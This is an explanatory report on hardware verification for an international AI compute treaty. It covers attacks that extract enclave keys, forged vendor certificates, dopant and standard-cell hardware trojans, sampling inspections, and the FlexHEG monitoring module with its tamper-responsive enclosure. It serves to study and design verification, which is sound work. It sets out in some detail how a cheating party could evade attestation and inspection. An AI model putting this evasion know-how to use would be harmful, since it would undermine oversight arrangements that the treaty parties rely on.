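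Many blockchain networks let anyone join by presenting a valid attestation report, so each machine's operator is untrusted and has physical access to it, much as under a treaty. In one such network, Secret, all participating machines shared a single master key. TEE.fail extracted a key from one machine's enclave and used it to get the master key for the whole network.

If the verifier instead keeps a list of the 1,250 declared servers and demands a separate report from each, a key from a server not on the list is useless. The prover must break into every server it wants to lie about. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and Intel notes that owners can show which machines they control by identifying their certificates.

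The prover needs to lie about only a few of the 1,250 servers. Hiding 1 per cent of the GPUs takes 13 servers. Four would be enough to exceed MIRI's strict threshold in a year if their chips ran at their peak rate, and ten would be enough at 40 per cent of that rate.

The prover can reuse the same equipment on each server, so cost is not an obstacle. Giving every server a separate key helps mainly because the prover must do the work on the declared machines, where someone may be watching, and must do it several times.

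AMD also gives each chip its own key, and TEE.fail did not obtain one. On Milan, an older generation, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) used software alone to extract the permanent secret from which the chip computes its signing keys. Anyone who has that secret can compute the key for any firmware version, including the latest, so updating the chip doesn't lock them out.

### Does the treaty therefore need dedicated hardware?

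The makers of commercial enclaves do not protect them against the owner, and in a treaty the owner is the suspect. But these attacks show that the parties need hardware built to resist its owner only if ordinary chips will stay as weak as they are and nobody can keep the owner away from them.

If anything, the first problem is worse than the published attacks suggest, because they come from small academic teams with little money. None of the five attacks in the table required opening the processor. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists opening the processor and disturbing the chip's voltage among the attacks that can break an enclave, and a state could do both. The prices leave out the researchers' time and expertise, but a state has plenty of each.

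A prover has to stay hidden every time it attacks, which favours the verifier. The researchers could crash their test machines as often as necessary, but an attack that works nine times in ten in a laboratory might be too risky for a prover. Since DDRop, however, the verifier can no longer count on the attack equipment being slow or conspicuous.

#### Stronger chips from the same makers

Products already on sale partly address some of the weaknesses. Intel recommends a stricter encryption mode against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode, available on its 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, checks whether anyone has altered the data. It does little against TEE.fail, which reads data without altering it, and the check alone does not detect old data substituted for current data.

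A full fix requires changing the part of the processor that encrypts memory. Intel has indicated that it cannot do this with an update to existing chips, so Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future. *TEE Anchor* also concludes that the fix must be in hardware. The old SGX chips show that designers can build stronger protection, at least for small amounts of memory, but Chuang and colleagues say that extending it to a terabyte is still a research problem.

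If Intel or AMD made an ordinary server chip that resisted this whole family of physical attacks, the case for a special device would be weaker. But it is unclear whether they want to. Both leave customers responsible for the risk from the owner's physical access, and most customers, who rent from large cloud companies, appear content with that.

Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection into the back of the silicon. The product appears to be Versal, a line of reconfigurable chips, rather than the processors that run AI servers. This protection would also do little against a device attached to the wires outside the chip.

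#### Guards, cameras and locked cages

All five attacks in the table require someone to touch the server or its memory, so the verifier could try to prevent that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspectors' access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras almost at once, whereas secure chips might take years.

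After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began checking that a machine was in a reputable cloud company's data centre before trusting its reports. *TEE Anchor* proposes having an organisation vouch for the machines it manages, as an indirect defence until better hardware is available. This works when the organisation is a neutral cloud company, but in a treaty the organisation is the prover, so its certificate would only confirm that the party the verifier distrusts holds the machine.

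The guards would also have to answer to the verifier. One option would be a locked cage around ordinary servers in the prover's building, with seals that both sides had inspected and cameras that both could watch. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that treaty hardware needs to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, but need not make it impossible. The risk of being exposed by a broken seal may be enough to deter a prover who wants to cheat without getting caught. The evidence has to come from the cage because the server itself may show no sign of tampering.

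Occasional inspections are a poor replacement for such a cage. If the prover has fitted devices in four of the 1,250 servers and inspectors open 50 at random, the inspectors have about a 15 per cent chance of finding any. The prover could also remove the devices after extracting the keys, and inspectors would then find nothing even if they opened every server.

Timing is a harder problem, because a prover that stole a key before the cameras were installed can still sign reports with it afterwards, however good the cameras are. Guarding therefore works only for machines that the verifier has watched since before the prover could touch them, or whose keys have been replaced since guarding began. For new servers, inspectors could follow the shipment from the factory. In a data centre that has been running unguarded for two years, the verifier would have to assume that the prover had already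 taken any key it could.

Repairs give the inspected state another chance to tamper with the hardware. Servers in a large data centre break down regularly, and technicians routinely replace memory modules. Since an attacker can install a DDRop board in minutes, every repair in the cage would need a witness who knew what the inside of that server should look like. It would be simpler, but more expensive, to remove broken servers permanently or replace them with ones that inspectors had guarded.

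Two governments that want an agreement could do all of this. Ordinary servers in a guarded cage may well be safer than a hardened device that the prover can study alone for a year. But this arrangement no longer relies on a commercial enclave alone, since much of its security comes from people, locks and rules that only the treaty would provide. The prover would also have to accept foreign cameras in a room full of its most valuable machines.

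#### Numerous but fixable?

Gloria Z accepts that today's enclaves are too vulnerable for a treaty, and says a state could fairly easily extract keys from the memory bus. Z nevertheless describes the security problems as "numerous and fixable". Complex systems always have bugs, but years of testing by friendly attackers can remove the easy ones. As AI becomes more capable, defences will need to be stronger, but repairs will also be faster.

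Some evidence supports this view. AMD and Intel fixed BadRAM in software. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) concerns an attack on the security processor. The attack requires physical access, so AMD could have called it out of scope, but it issued patches for its server processors from the 7003 series to the 9005. It has also prepared fixes for Mior.

New attacks appear often, and fixes take time to reach the machines. Mior became public in November 2026, and AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware to fix it in December, after which each data centre still had to install it. StackWarp, published in January 2026, lets a hostile host run its own code inside protected virtual machines on every AMD generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. *Mior* says in its summary that the attack corrupts the chip's internal routing "yet again". A treaty body that relied on these processors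 would often have to trust machines with a known flaw and no fix installed.

Software and firmware flaws look fixable in Z's sense, one after another, though a verifier would have to assume that the prover knew of some unpublished ones. The weak memory encryption looks harder to fix because it is a design decision. It will remain until a maker sells chips designed differently and data centres replace the old ones. Neither Intel nor AMD has committed to such a redesign in its replies to these attacks.

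### What this means for a new module

Current commercial enclaves cannot be the only safeguard where the prover has unsupervised access to the servers, because the prover could sign false reports with equipment that costs less than a laptop. Checks that do not rely on the chip's reports, such as replaying sampled work or measuring power use, would still make cheating harder. For example, if the prover falsely claimed that the four servers were answering users' questions, the verifier could ask to see the answers.

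A module built for the treaty would not necessarily survive. The researchers defeated products whose makers had openly declined to defend against this kind of attack, so their success is weak evidence about a device designed to resist it. There is also no record of such a module withstanding attacks, because no treaty uses one.

Because a module would run a small program on little data, it could keep everything in memory inside its own chip, leaving no memory bus to tap. But it would still contain a signing key worth stealing, and it would have to learn what the AI chip was doing through wires that the prover might reach. A prover who could feed it old or altered signals could make it sign a report based on false data. The usual answer is to enclose the module and the AI chip in a casing that erases the keys when someone opens it, but security would then depend on whether the prover could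 defeat the casing. The casing also would not help if somebody had copied the key in the factory.

Few outsiders would look for faults in the module, so the prover might be the first to attack it seriously, unless both sides had already paid teams to try to break it.

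## Who holds the keys and who made the chip

A prover with the chip maker's help could forge a server's reports without opening the server. Every signing key in an enclave depends on a secret that originates in the factory, and verifiers accept the key only because the maker vouches for it.

### From the factory to a valid signature

The maker burns a different secret into each chip, as Gloria Z describes. A valid signature alone shows only that somebody has a key, so the maker also runs a *certificate authority*, a service that issues certificates, which are signed statements that a given key belongs to a genuine chip. A verifier follows these certificates back to the maker's root key, whose public half anyone can look up.

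Suppose an employee of the certificate authority wants to help a prover hide a server. The employee creates a new key pair on a laptop and has the authority certify the pair as belonging to a chip in the declared data centre that runs the latest firmware. The laptop can then sign a report that contains the fingerprint of the approved software and the verifier's nonce. The verifier checks the signature, the certificates, the firmware version and the nonce, and finds nothing wrong.

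A list of declared servers limits the damage from a key stolen elsewhere, but it protects less here because a false certificate can name any chip on the list. The verifier could record each server's public key on a first visit and treat a second certificate for the same chip as a warning. But AMD's chips change their signing key with each firmware update, so inspectors would have to keep confirming that the new keys came from the right chips. Recording keys would not help if the maker had kept a copy of the secret it burned into each chip, because the forgeries would then be signed with the right key.

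Makers normally also approve their chips' firmware. Baker and colleagues note that firmware reports its own identity when a chip starts, so a malicious version could report a false one. They suggest that it may be possible to transfer this approval power from the maker to the verifier. The prover would then have to worry about what the verifier might approve.

### When the vendor answers to one side

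Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies. If American data centres ran on their chips, China would have to rely on certificates from companies under the jurisdiction of the government it was inspecting. That government could press a company to secretly issue a few false certificates. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable. Cankaya considers it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone their own. Neither gives an example of a chip maker forging reports for a government, and a company that did so would risk its reputation with every other customer. But China could not rule out forgery by examining the reports.

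The United States would have the same doubt about Chinese data centres that use Chinese chips. Huawei is among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips, but Washington would trust a Huawei certificate about as little as Beijing would trust one from Intel.

If a Chinese data centre used American chips, the United States would have little reason to fear false certificates, though China, as the prover, could still extract keys physically. China would have to consider whether the chips contained hidden spying functions. It might also fear that the United States would have the vendor revoke the certificates of compliant machines to make them appear to violate the treaty. Vendor certificates are therefore most convincing to a verifier when the vendor is on its side, and both states could have that advantage only if each bought its AI chips from the other.

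American officials worried about foreign chips long before anyone proposed an AI treaty. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, recall that a US Defense Department advisory board published its concern in 2005 about the military's reliance on chips made abroad. They also mention VisionTech, a chip broker charged in 2010 with selling fake chips, many meant for train brakes, fighter-jet radar and missile control. That was commercial fraud, but it shows that chips of unknown origin can get into very sensitive equipment.

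### Changes that leave the layout intact

Most companies that design chips do not own an advanced factory, so they send the finished layout to a *foundry*, a company that makes chips for others. A verifier who fully trusts the vendor may still have reason to distrust the chip, because the foundry could have added a *hardware trojan*, a hidden malicious change to the circuits.

Inspectors can look for trojans by taking a chip apart, photographing each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the design. Becker and colleagues designed a trojan to defeat this check. Transistors rely on traces of other elements, called dopants, that the factory adds to make some areas of the silicon positive-type and others negative-type. The team swapped only the type of dopant in a few spots and left every wire and transistor in place.

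Their simplest example is an inverter, a gate with two transistors that turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. One transistor can connect the output to the power supply, and the other can connect it to ground. The wrong dopant leaves the wiring looking the same but turns the first transistor into a permanent connection and cuts off the second, so the gate always outputs 1.

A few stuck gates can ruin a random number generator. The team used a design derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which produces 128-bit numbers by encrypting a counter *c* with a secret key *K*:

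*r* = AES<sub>*K*</sub>(*c*).

If an attacker fixes *K* and all but *n* bits of *c*, the generator can produce only 2<sup>*n*</sup> different numbers instead of 2<sup>128</sup>. With *n* = 32, that is about 4.3 billion, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. The numbers still look random because they are encrypted, and the altered design passed its built-in self-test and the US standards agency's statistical tests. If an enclave or a dedicated module made its signing key from such numbers, anyone who knew about the change could find the key by guessing.

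The team did not alter Intel's chips, and it knew of no hardware trojan found in use. Its change was also easier to detect than it had assumed. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, stripped a chip that used the same dopant trick down to the layer where the wires meet the silicon. Their electron microscope could tell the dopants apart, but this took up to 16 times as many images as inspecting a layer of wiring. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) calls such detection possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice for large, modern designs. Cankaya describes dopant trojans as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope, which is probably fair for a large AI processor but too pessimistic for a small chip.

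An attacker with access to a chip's layout file can also tamper with the design without changing the dopants. Designers assemble circuits from a library of ready-made blocks called standard cells, and the attacker can swap one cell for another. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) examined four libraries, for chips with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. Each library had cells that did different jobs, usually opposite ones, but looked almost or exactly alike under the microscope. The team's method could not tell apart five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre library.

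The team then swapped two cells in a 28-nanometre layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core. The swap made the processor treat every program as having the highest privileges, so any program could read secret keys. The team did not manufacture the chip. The owner of such a chip would notice the change as soon as an ordinary program entered a protected area. A trojan that stayed dormant until triggered would be harder to notice but would need many more swaps.

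### A new module comes from a factory too

A module built for the treaty would also need a signing key, an authority to certify the key and a factory to make the module. If anything, a state would have more reason to tamper with a device whose only purpose was to report on it. Publishing the design would not prevent tampering. Ibex's design is public, and the swaps in Dorschel's experiment were made after the layout was finished. Unless the parties also check how the module was made, they will be trusting its factory instead of a commercial chipmaker's.

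However, a module would be easier to check than an AI chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes an earlier study in which researchers compared real chips with design files that they had secretly altered in 40 places. Their software found 37 of the changes and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, few enough for people to check by hand.

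The Bochum team hoped that cleaner samples, better microscopes and better software would catch the rest. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images with a new method and found all the planted changes, so better software was enough for those. But neither better software nor a better microscope helps much when two cells have the same visible pattern. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to happen more often as features shrink, although they tested only one library at 28 nanometres.

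AI chips need very small features to be competitive, but a small monitoring module might work with an older process, such as 40 nanometres, if it did not have to be very fast. This is a better argument for dedicated hardware than its new design.

Designers can also avoid the confusable cells. Leaving nine cell types out of the 28-nanometre Ibex increased its area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent, and changed its timing by 0.047 per cent. A commercial chip maker could do the same, so this remedy does not require a special module. It works only against attackers who swap cells, and Dorschel and colleagues say there is no practical defence against a foundry that can change anything.

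### Trusting fewer people

Open designs let both states look for backdoors before anyone makes the chip. Besides OpenTitan and Caliptra, Gloria Z names Tropic Square as a source of open chip designs. She also praises a write-up of Project Sovereign for describing what verifiable hardware would look like and how to achieve it.

The states would still have to show that the finished chip matches the plans. A reproducible build does this for software, but chip design tools may produce a different layout on each run. Baker and colleagues cite a figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores working on a single modern design. They also warn that a chip could contain a decoy, a perfect copy of an open root of trust that has no control over the rest of the circuit.

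Another remedy prevents the maker from keeping a copy of the key. A *physically unclonable function* (PUF) is a circuit that derives a secret from the tiny random differences that manufacturing leaves in each chip, so nobody chooses or installs the secret. Gloria Z thinks key provenance always requires trust unless a method like this ties the keys to the chips.

Someone must still record which key belongs to which chip, and a vendor that kept this record alone could add false entries. Two states could keep it jointly. They would also have to confirm that the circuit was a real PUF, because a dishonest factory could substitute one that produced a secret the factory had chosen. PUFs therefore make inspecting the chip more important. Cankaya considers them a helpful layer of defence but would not rely on them alone.

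The states could also require several independent keys. For example, each report might need two signatures, one from a key certified by an American authority and one from a key certified by a Chinese authority. Neither authority could then forge a report alone, which would largely solve the problem of the false certificate. But either state could block all reports by withdrawing its certificate. And if both keys were in the same chip, a single trojan could leak them both. Keeping them in separate chips from separate factories would be safer, but that is close to a system in which each state relies only on its own processors.

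In split manufacture, one factory makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and a second adds the upper layers, so the first never receives the full design and finds it harder to choose what to sabotage. Publishing the layout, as open designs do, weakens this protection because the first factory can then see what it is building. The first factory also controls the dopants and standard cells, where the trojans described above would go.

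### Destroying a sample

None of these measures removes the need to look inside finished chips. Baker and colleagues suggest overseeing manufacture, inspecting a random sample of chips, or both. Inspectors would strip each sampled chip layer by layer, scan the layers, and check that the images match the declared layout and that the layout matches the declared circuit. Companies already use such methods to study failed chips and settle patent disputes, but Baker and colleagues class them as technically ambitious when the aim is strong security.

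The inspection ruins the chip, so inspectors cannot examine every one. As *Design for Assurance* (2023) points out, this is a problem when only a few chips in a large batch contain trojans. Suppose that a share *f* of the chips is altered, that inspecting an altered chip reveals the change with probability *d*, and that inspectors choose *n* chips at random. Each chosen chip exposes the cheating with probability *fd*. The chance that at least one of them does is

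*P* = 1 − (1 − *fd*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Share altered (*f*) | Chance of spotting the change (*d*) | Chips to destroy for 95% confidence (*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 29 |
| 1% | 1 | about 300 |
| 1% | 0.1 | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 0.01 | about 30,000 |

Baker and colleagues give a price of $30,000 for an NVIDIA H100. At that price, 300 chips would cost $9 million and 30,000 would cost $900 million. Small modules would presumably be much cheaper to destroy.

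Chip manufacturing helps the verifier because it makes tampering with only a few chips harder. Factories print many chips through the same masks, which act as stencils. A cheat who alters a mask, or the file used to make it, therefore alters every chip printed from it, or at least a fixed share of them. To alter only 1 per cent of a batch, the factory would probably need extra masks or a separate production run, and more people would have to keep the secret.

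After manufacture, a cheat can replace a few chips with fakes. In the earlier example of a data centre with 1,250 servers, four dishonest servers were enough to exceed MIRI's strict threshold in a year. If each server had one module and four were fakes, inspectors who sampled only that building's modules would have to destroy about 660 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake.

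The parties could do much better by inspecting the modules before handing them out. They might make 100,000, inspect 935 at random, destroying them in the process, and then pick the building's 1,250 at random from the rest. To get an average of four fakes into the building, a cheat would have to plant about 320 in the batch, and the inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The parties would then have to guard the modules so that no one could swap them on the way to the data centre.

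The chance of spotting a change, *d*, is harder to estimate. The Bochum figure of 0.925 (37 out of 40) is the share of planted changes the software found, not the chance of exposing an altered chip. The formula also assumes that each inspection is a fresh chance to spot the change. That is reasonable if a speck of dust hid the change on one chip, because the next chip will probably be clean. But if the attacker used two cells that look identical, *d* is zero for every chip, and destroying the whole batch would reveal nothing. Before choosing a sample size, the parties should therefore make sure that their method can detect each kind of change they fear.

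Inspecting chips faster can also lower *d*. Some modern chips have up to 100 layers, and inspecting them one by one might take too long. To save time, Baker and colleagues suggest using many electron beams, processing several samples together, and scanning separate copies of the chip at the same time, one for each layer. But each copy then reveals only one layer. If a trojan shows in just one of 100 layers, a copy has at best a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, as in the last row of the table. Inspectors could instead concentrate on the part of the chip that holds the keys, but they might then miss a trojan elsewhere that could reach those keys.

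Sampling works for commercial chips as well as modules, including chips made years ago in factories that nobody was overseeing. The main obstacle is that inspectors need a layout to compare the pictures with, so the vendor would have to show its most valuable designs to a rival state. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may harm vendors less than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs, though vendors may still object. Two states that commissioned a module themselves could make disclosure a condition of the contract.

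### When the signature scheme has to change

A signature is secure only as long as nobody finds a quick way to solve the mathematical problem behind it. Anyone who did could forge reports without stealing a key or corrupting a factory. This matters for hardware that might stay in place for a decade, because some of the code a chip runs first when it starts up is permanent, and Baker and colleagues note that flaws in it can be impossible to patch.

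In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using one of its AI models had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack did not affect any systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks AI could hardly have become good at breaking codes at a better time, because the world is already replacing its older schemes and can test the new ones before adopting them. That is true for software, but a chip designed during the changeover could be stuck with a scheme that later proves weak.

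A long-lived module should therefore have a replaceable signature scheme. But anyone who can install a new scheme can also install a weak one, so both states would have to approve any change. A dispute between them could leave the old scheme in use after it had been broken.

The module would also have to prove that its new key was genuine. A signature made with the old scheme would not prove this if somebody had already broken that scheme. The parties could prepare by giving each module two unrelated signature schemes from the start and requiring both signatures on every report. If one scheme failed, the module could sign the new key with the other. With only one scheme, inspectors would have to visit every module and record its new key in person.

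## How a dedicated verification module would work

The most detailed design for a dedicated module is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned three reports on it, published in April 2025. Petrie and colleagues wrote the overview. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses the module's use between states.

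Aarne and Petrie expect commercial designs to fall short because chip makers sacrifice security testing to get products to market quickly, and few customers can judge how secure a chip is. They think a slower, open design process could do better. In their design, a guarantee processor monitors an AI chip from inside a sealed casing called the secure enclosure.

### One training run, step by step

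Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and each AI chip in the earlier example of a 10,000-chip data centre has its own module. If a developer started a training run on all the chips at full speed, the run would reach the limit in about 116 days.

In the most robust version of the design, data reaches each AI chip through an *interlock*, a component on the chip's only connection to the outside. The interlock decrypts what comes in, encrypts what goes out, and lets the guarantee processor read both. The guarantee processor therefore has its own record of the chip's inputs, even if the chip's logs are false.

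Next, the guarantee processor works out how many operations the chip has done. Petrie and Aarne suggest reading the chip's own counters, examining the instructions sent to it, or estimating the number from its power use. Power readings give only an approximate count, but they are hard to falsify without altering the hardware.

Adding up the counts from many chips can count the same work twice, because chips constantly exchange results. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000 operations in total.

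Each module therefore keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed to its data. It starts from zero, after a power cut long enough to clear the chip's memory, and sends its whole list along with any data that leaves. Let *n*(*s*) be the module's count for chip *s*, and *m*(*s*) the count in a list that has just arrived. The module then updates its own list and adds it up:

*n*(*s*) ← max(*n*(*s*), *m*(*s*)), total = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *n*(*s*).

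In the example, A's list ends up with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which is right.

Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so the list for 10,000 chips would be 300 kilobytes, which a fast network card could send in 3 microseconds. For a million chips, the list would be 30 megabytes and take 0.3 milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne consider this delay insignificant because chips typically exchange gigabytes at a time. The delay would matter if a million chips exchanged small messages thousands of times a second, but some modules could then summarise the counts of whole groups.

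A developer could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model outside the system and bringing it back labelled as training data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect samples of the incoming data and sign its fingerprint. Alternatively, the module could accept only data whose fingerprint someone had registered months earlier. With a three-month delay, a developer who tried to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations in stages of 10<sup>26</sup> would spend more than two years waiting.

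Neither defence suits a service that answers users' questions, because its inputs are always new. Petrie and Aarne propose letting in small amounts of unexplained data and keeping a running total. That seems workable for text, because a million 4-kilobyte questions total 4 gigabytes, whereas the weights of a large model can fill a terabyte.

At the end of the run, the guarantee processor compares the total with the limit and signs a certificate. The certificate only needs to show that a model with a particular fingerprint took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the verifier doesn't learn the exact total or the weights. If the parties had agreed to enforce the limit, the interlock would also stop passing data before the run exceeded it.

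A certificate for one model does not show that the chips trained nothing else. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose having the modules issue receipts for all work and idle time, and checking that the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity. Commercial enclaves cannot yet do this.

### Understanding what the AI chip is doing

Operation counts are unusually easy to summarise. But to enforce a rule about training methods, such as a ban on reinforcement learning (training by reward), the modules would have to determine which operations the chips performed and in what order.

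Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer's software declare each operation as it happens. The declarations form a *compute graph*, a record of every step and the data that went into it. The guarantee processor would redo a random sample of the steps and check that the results match. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be as fast as one of the 192 computing units in an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. If it could recheck one result in 192, a prover who falsified 1,000 results would have about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection, or (191/192)<sup>1000</sup>.

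That calculation assumes that the guarantee processor reads the chip's memory correctly. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify the readings as they pass through other components. Rechecking declared steps also does not reveal undeclared steps that the prover ran between them. The module would need a trustworthy count of the chip's total work to find those.

The speed requirement also weakens one of the best arguments for a dedicated module, that a small, slow chip is easier to inspect. For an AI chip that does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, one part in 192 is about 5 trillion operations a second. A small chip made with an old 40-nanometre process could reach that speed only with difficulty. Petrie and Aarne say a slower processor could work, but it would check less. If it rechecked only one result in 10,000, a prover who falsified 1,000 results would escape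 about 90 per cent of the time.

Encryption is another burden. Petrie and Aarne estimate what it would take for an H100, as a share of the chip's computing power:

| Traffic to encrypt | Speed | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| With the CPU and the wider network | 128 gigabytes a second | 0.5% |
| With nearby GPUs over NVLink | 900 gigabytes a second | 3% |
| With the chip's own memory | 3,000 gigabytes a second | 11% |

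Special circuits can do this work more efficiently, and many network cards already contain them. But an interlock has to keep up with each new generation of AI chips, so the two states would have to inspect a new design every few years. A device that only measured power could stay the same for longer.

The logs could also become very large. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip starts ten operations a second and that describing each operation takes a kilobyte. Ten thousand chips would then produce 100 megabytes a second, and a million would produce 10 gigabytes a second, more than a solid-state drive can record. These figures may be too low, because some software issues hundreds of commands for every word a model generates. The modules would have to summarise the graph as they recorded it, and nobody has shown how to do that for most rules.

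There are simpler ways to classify work. The module could look for patterns in power use and traffic that are typical of training, but a state could privately adjust a forbidden workload until it passed. Letting developers use the chips only through approved software would make checking easier but restrict legitimate research. Petrie and Aarne also suggest running a language model inside the system to check the logs for disguised work. The developer's secrets could stay inside the system, but the parties would have to trust the model's output.

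### The secure enclosure

The casing has to stop a prover from feeding the guarantee processor false signals or copying its signing key, or at least leave evidence of the attempt.

A *tamper-evident* casing shows inspectors afterwards that someone has broken in. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and cameras from nuclear monitoring, but note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals.

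A *tamper-responsive* casing reacts as soon as it detects an attack. A fine conductive mesh runs through its walls, and a circuit measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if a drill breaks a strand. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, odd voltages and sudden changes in temperature. A battery keeps the sensors running when someone unplugs the server. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on the same project, proposes treating the loss of battery power as an attack.

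The mildest response is to erase the signing key and other secrets. The module can then no longer sign reports, and the verifier notices that the module's regular "all OK" messages have stopped. The harshest response is to destroy the AI chip. Capacitors could send a damaging surge through it, even if the chip was not designed for this. Chip makers could also build in millions of *antifuses*, tiny open connections that a high voltage permanently closes, and design the chip to fail once they close. A more experimental idea is to burn the circuits with a reactive material called nanothermite.

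A physically unclonable function could remove the need for the battery. If the secret it produced depended on the casing's mesh, breaking the mesh would destroy the secret. But reading the function might take seconds, and the module must respond to some attacks within milliseconds.

#### Heat and repairs

The casing also has to let heat out. A Blackwell B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. According to a calculation in the interim report, 2 centimetres of solid copper between a 700-watt chip and its cooling system would make the chip about 42 °C hotter than the outside of the copper. That might be tolerable, but the same copper over a 1,200-watt chip of equal area would add about 73 °C. The alternative is to make holes in the wall for air or liquid to pass through. Air could pass through a metal foam that blocks any straight path for a probe. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside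 the casing and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

Repairs are probably a bigger problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians can fix many faults without touching the chip, but some require opening the server, and ideally nobody would open a sealed module.

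The number of chips in each enclosure therefore matters a lot. In the example data centre, a prover would need 32 unmonitored chips to exceed MIRI's strict threshold within a year. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of chips fail each year and that each attempt to breach an enclosure has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed.

| AI chips per enclosure | Chance that at least one chip fails in a year | Enclosures to breach for 32 chips | Chance of breaching them all unnoticed |
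|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 32 | 3% |
| 8 | 34% | 4 | 66% |
| 72 | 98% | 1 | 90% |

Small enclosures are better on both counts, but they must fit closely around a particular chip, so they take longer to design. Large ones could match standard server racks. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding spare chips to a large enclosure so it can keep working after a few failures. This is easier in NVIDIA's racks, where every chip connects to central switches, than in the grids Google uses for its own AI chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between the others.

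#### False alarms

If the casing destroys the chip, a false alarm could waste about $30,000 of hardware. If it only erases keys, a false alarm would cost less but could do more damage to trust, because the module would look exactly like one that the prover had attacked. The interim report calls for thorough testing of the false-alarm rate but gives no figure for it. The parties would need one to tell a bad batch of sensors from repeated cheating.

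A rival might also try to trigger the tamper response. Petrie and colleagues therefore keep it separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set it off over the network.

### The record of bank security modules

Banks have used sealed devices of this kind, called *hardware security modules*, for decades. A hardware security module is a small computer that holds secret keys and uses them without revealing them, for example to check the PINs that customers type into cash machines. FIPS 140, a US government standard, grades these devices from Level 1 to Level 4. A Level 4 device must detect a physical break-in from any direction and erase its secrets, and it must cope with abnormal voltages and temperatures.

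When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, four devices had Level 4 certificates, all made by IBM or Private Machines, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. That is encouraging, but the makers publish little about how the protection works, which makes it harder for outsiders to test. A state that broke one of the devices would also have good reason to keep quiet.

In 2001, Richard Clayton and Mike Bond of the University of Cambridge extracted a key from an older IBM module, the 4758, without opening it. The 4758 was a card that plugged into an ordinary computer, and its hardware had a Level 4 certificate. They exploited a flaw in the commands that IBM's banking software accepted. An insider needed about 20 minutes with the machine, after which a $995 circuit board took about two days to find the key by trial and error.

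The casing of IBM's 4758 secure coprocessor was stronger than its software. That is a reason to give a treaty module very few commands, but FlexHEG is meant to run many kinds of rules and to accept new ones later. Each added rule could introduce a flaw like the one in the 4758's software.

A bank's module also has an easier job. A plug-in card of the 4758's generation could draw at most 25 watts, about a fiftieth of the heat a B200 gives off, and it handled short messages instead of hundreds of gigabytes a second. The bank wants its module to work and worries mainly about thieves and dishonest employees, while a treaty prover may want to defeat the module and has years and a national laboratory to help it do so.

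The designers have become less optimistic about resisting such attacks. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. A year later, Petrie and Aarne judged that states probably could, and that the open question was the cost per device.

### Between a software update and a new chip

FlexHEG does not require a new chip. Petrie and Aarne compare several places where its monitoring could run, including parts already in commercial servers.

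| Where the monitoring runs | What it can see | How a prover might get round it | New design needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing enclave | software and data loaded into the enclave | extract a signing key, or run other software outside the enclave | software |
| Security processor already in the GPU | nearly everything in the chip, including its memory | disturb the voltage at start-up to load unapproved firmware | firmware that the chip maker signs |
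| Server control module | power use, and possibly GPU memory | falsify readings, since the main flow of data bypasses it | a replacement plug-in module |
| Network card | traffic between servers, and possibly GPU memory | keep work within one server or rack, or falsify memory readings | new firmware or a new card |
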